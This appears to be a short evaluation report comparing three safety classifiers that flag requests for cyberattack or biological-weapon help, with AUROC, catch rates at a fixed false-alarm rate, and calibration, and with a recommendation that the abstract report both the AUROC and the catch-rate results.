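> Guard K predicts whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It divides a total probability of 1 among harmless, cyberattack and biological weapon. The test label is "either kind of misuse", so the score is the sum of the two misuse probabilities. The Guard K team chose this score, and AUROC with half credit for ties as the main metric, before running any model on the test set, which has 1,000 misuse requests and 10,000 harmless ones. Guard K's AUROC is 0.962 and Guard L's is 0.951, a difference of 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.019). Guard L outputs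 a single probability of misuse, which the team used directly as its score. The team used the same code and unrounded outputs for both guards. It also tried the larger of Guard K's two misuse probabilities, which gave an AUROC of 0.957, and calculated no other versions. The team set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of a separate sample of 10,000 harmless requests. On the test set, Guard K caught 68% of misuse and flagged 1.1% of harmless requests, while Guard L caught 74% and flagged 0.9%. Guard M returns only labels, so the team left it out of the AUROC comparison. It caught 61% of misuse and flagged 2.3% of harmless requests. The Brier score is 0.034 for Guard K and 0.031 for Guard L, compared with 0.083 for a constant forecast equal to the overall share of misuse. Guard K overstates the risk, since its average predicted probability of misuse is 11.5% and the actual share is 9.1%. The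 evaluation code is public, and independent auditors can request the labels and all three guards' outputs for every test request.

Guard K scores higher on the main metric, but Guard L is the better choice for an operator who can accept false alarms on about 1% of harmless requests. The abstract should include both results, because many readers will see only the abstract: "Guard K has a higher AUROC than Guard L (0.962 against 0.951), but at a false-positive rate of about 1% it catches less misuse (68% against 74%)."
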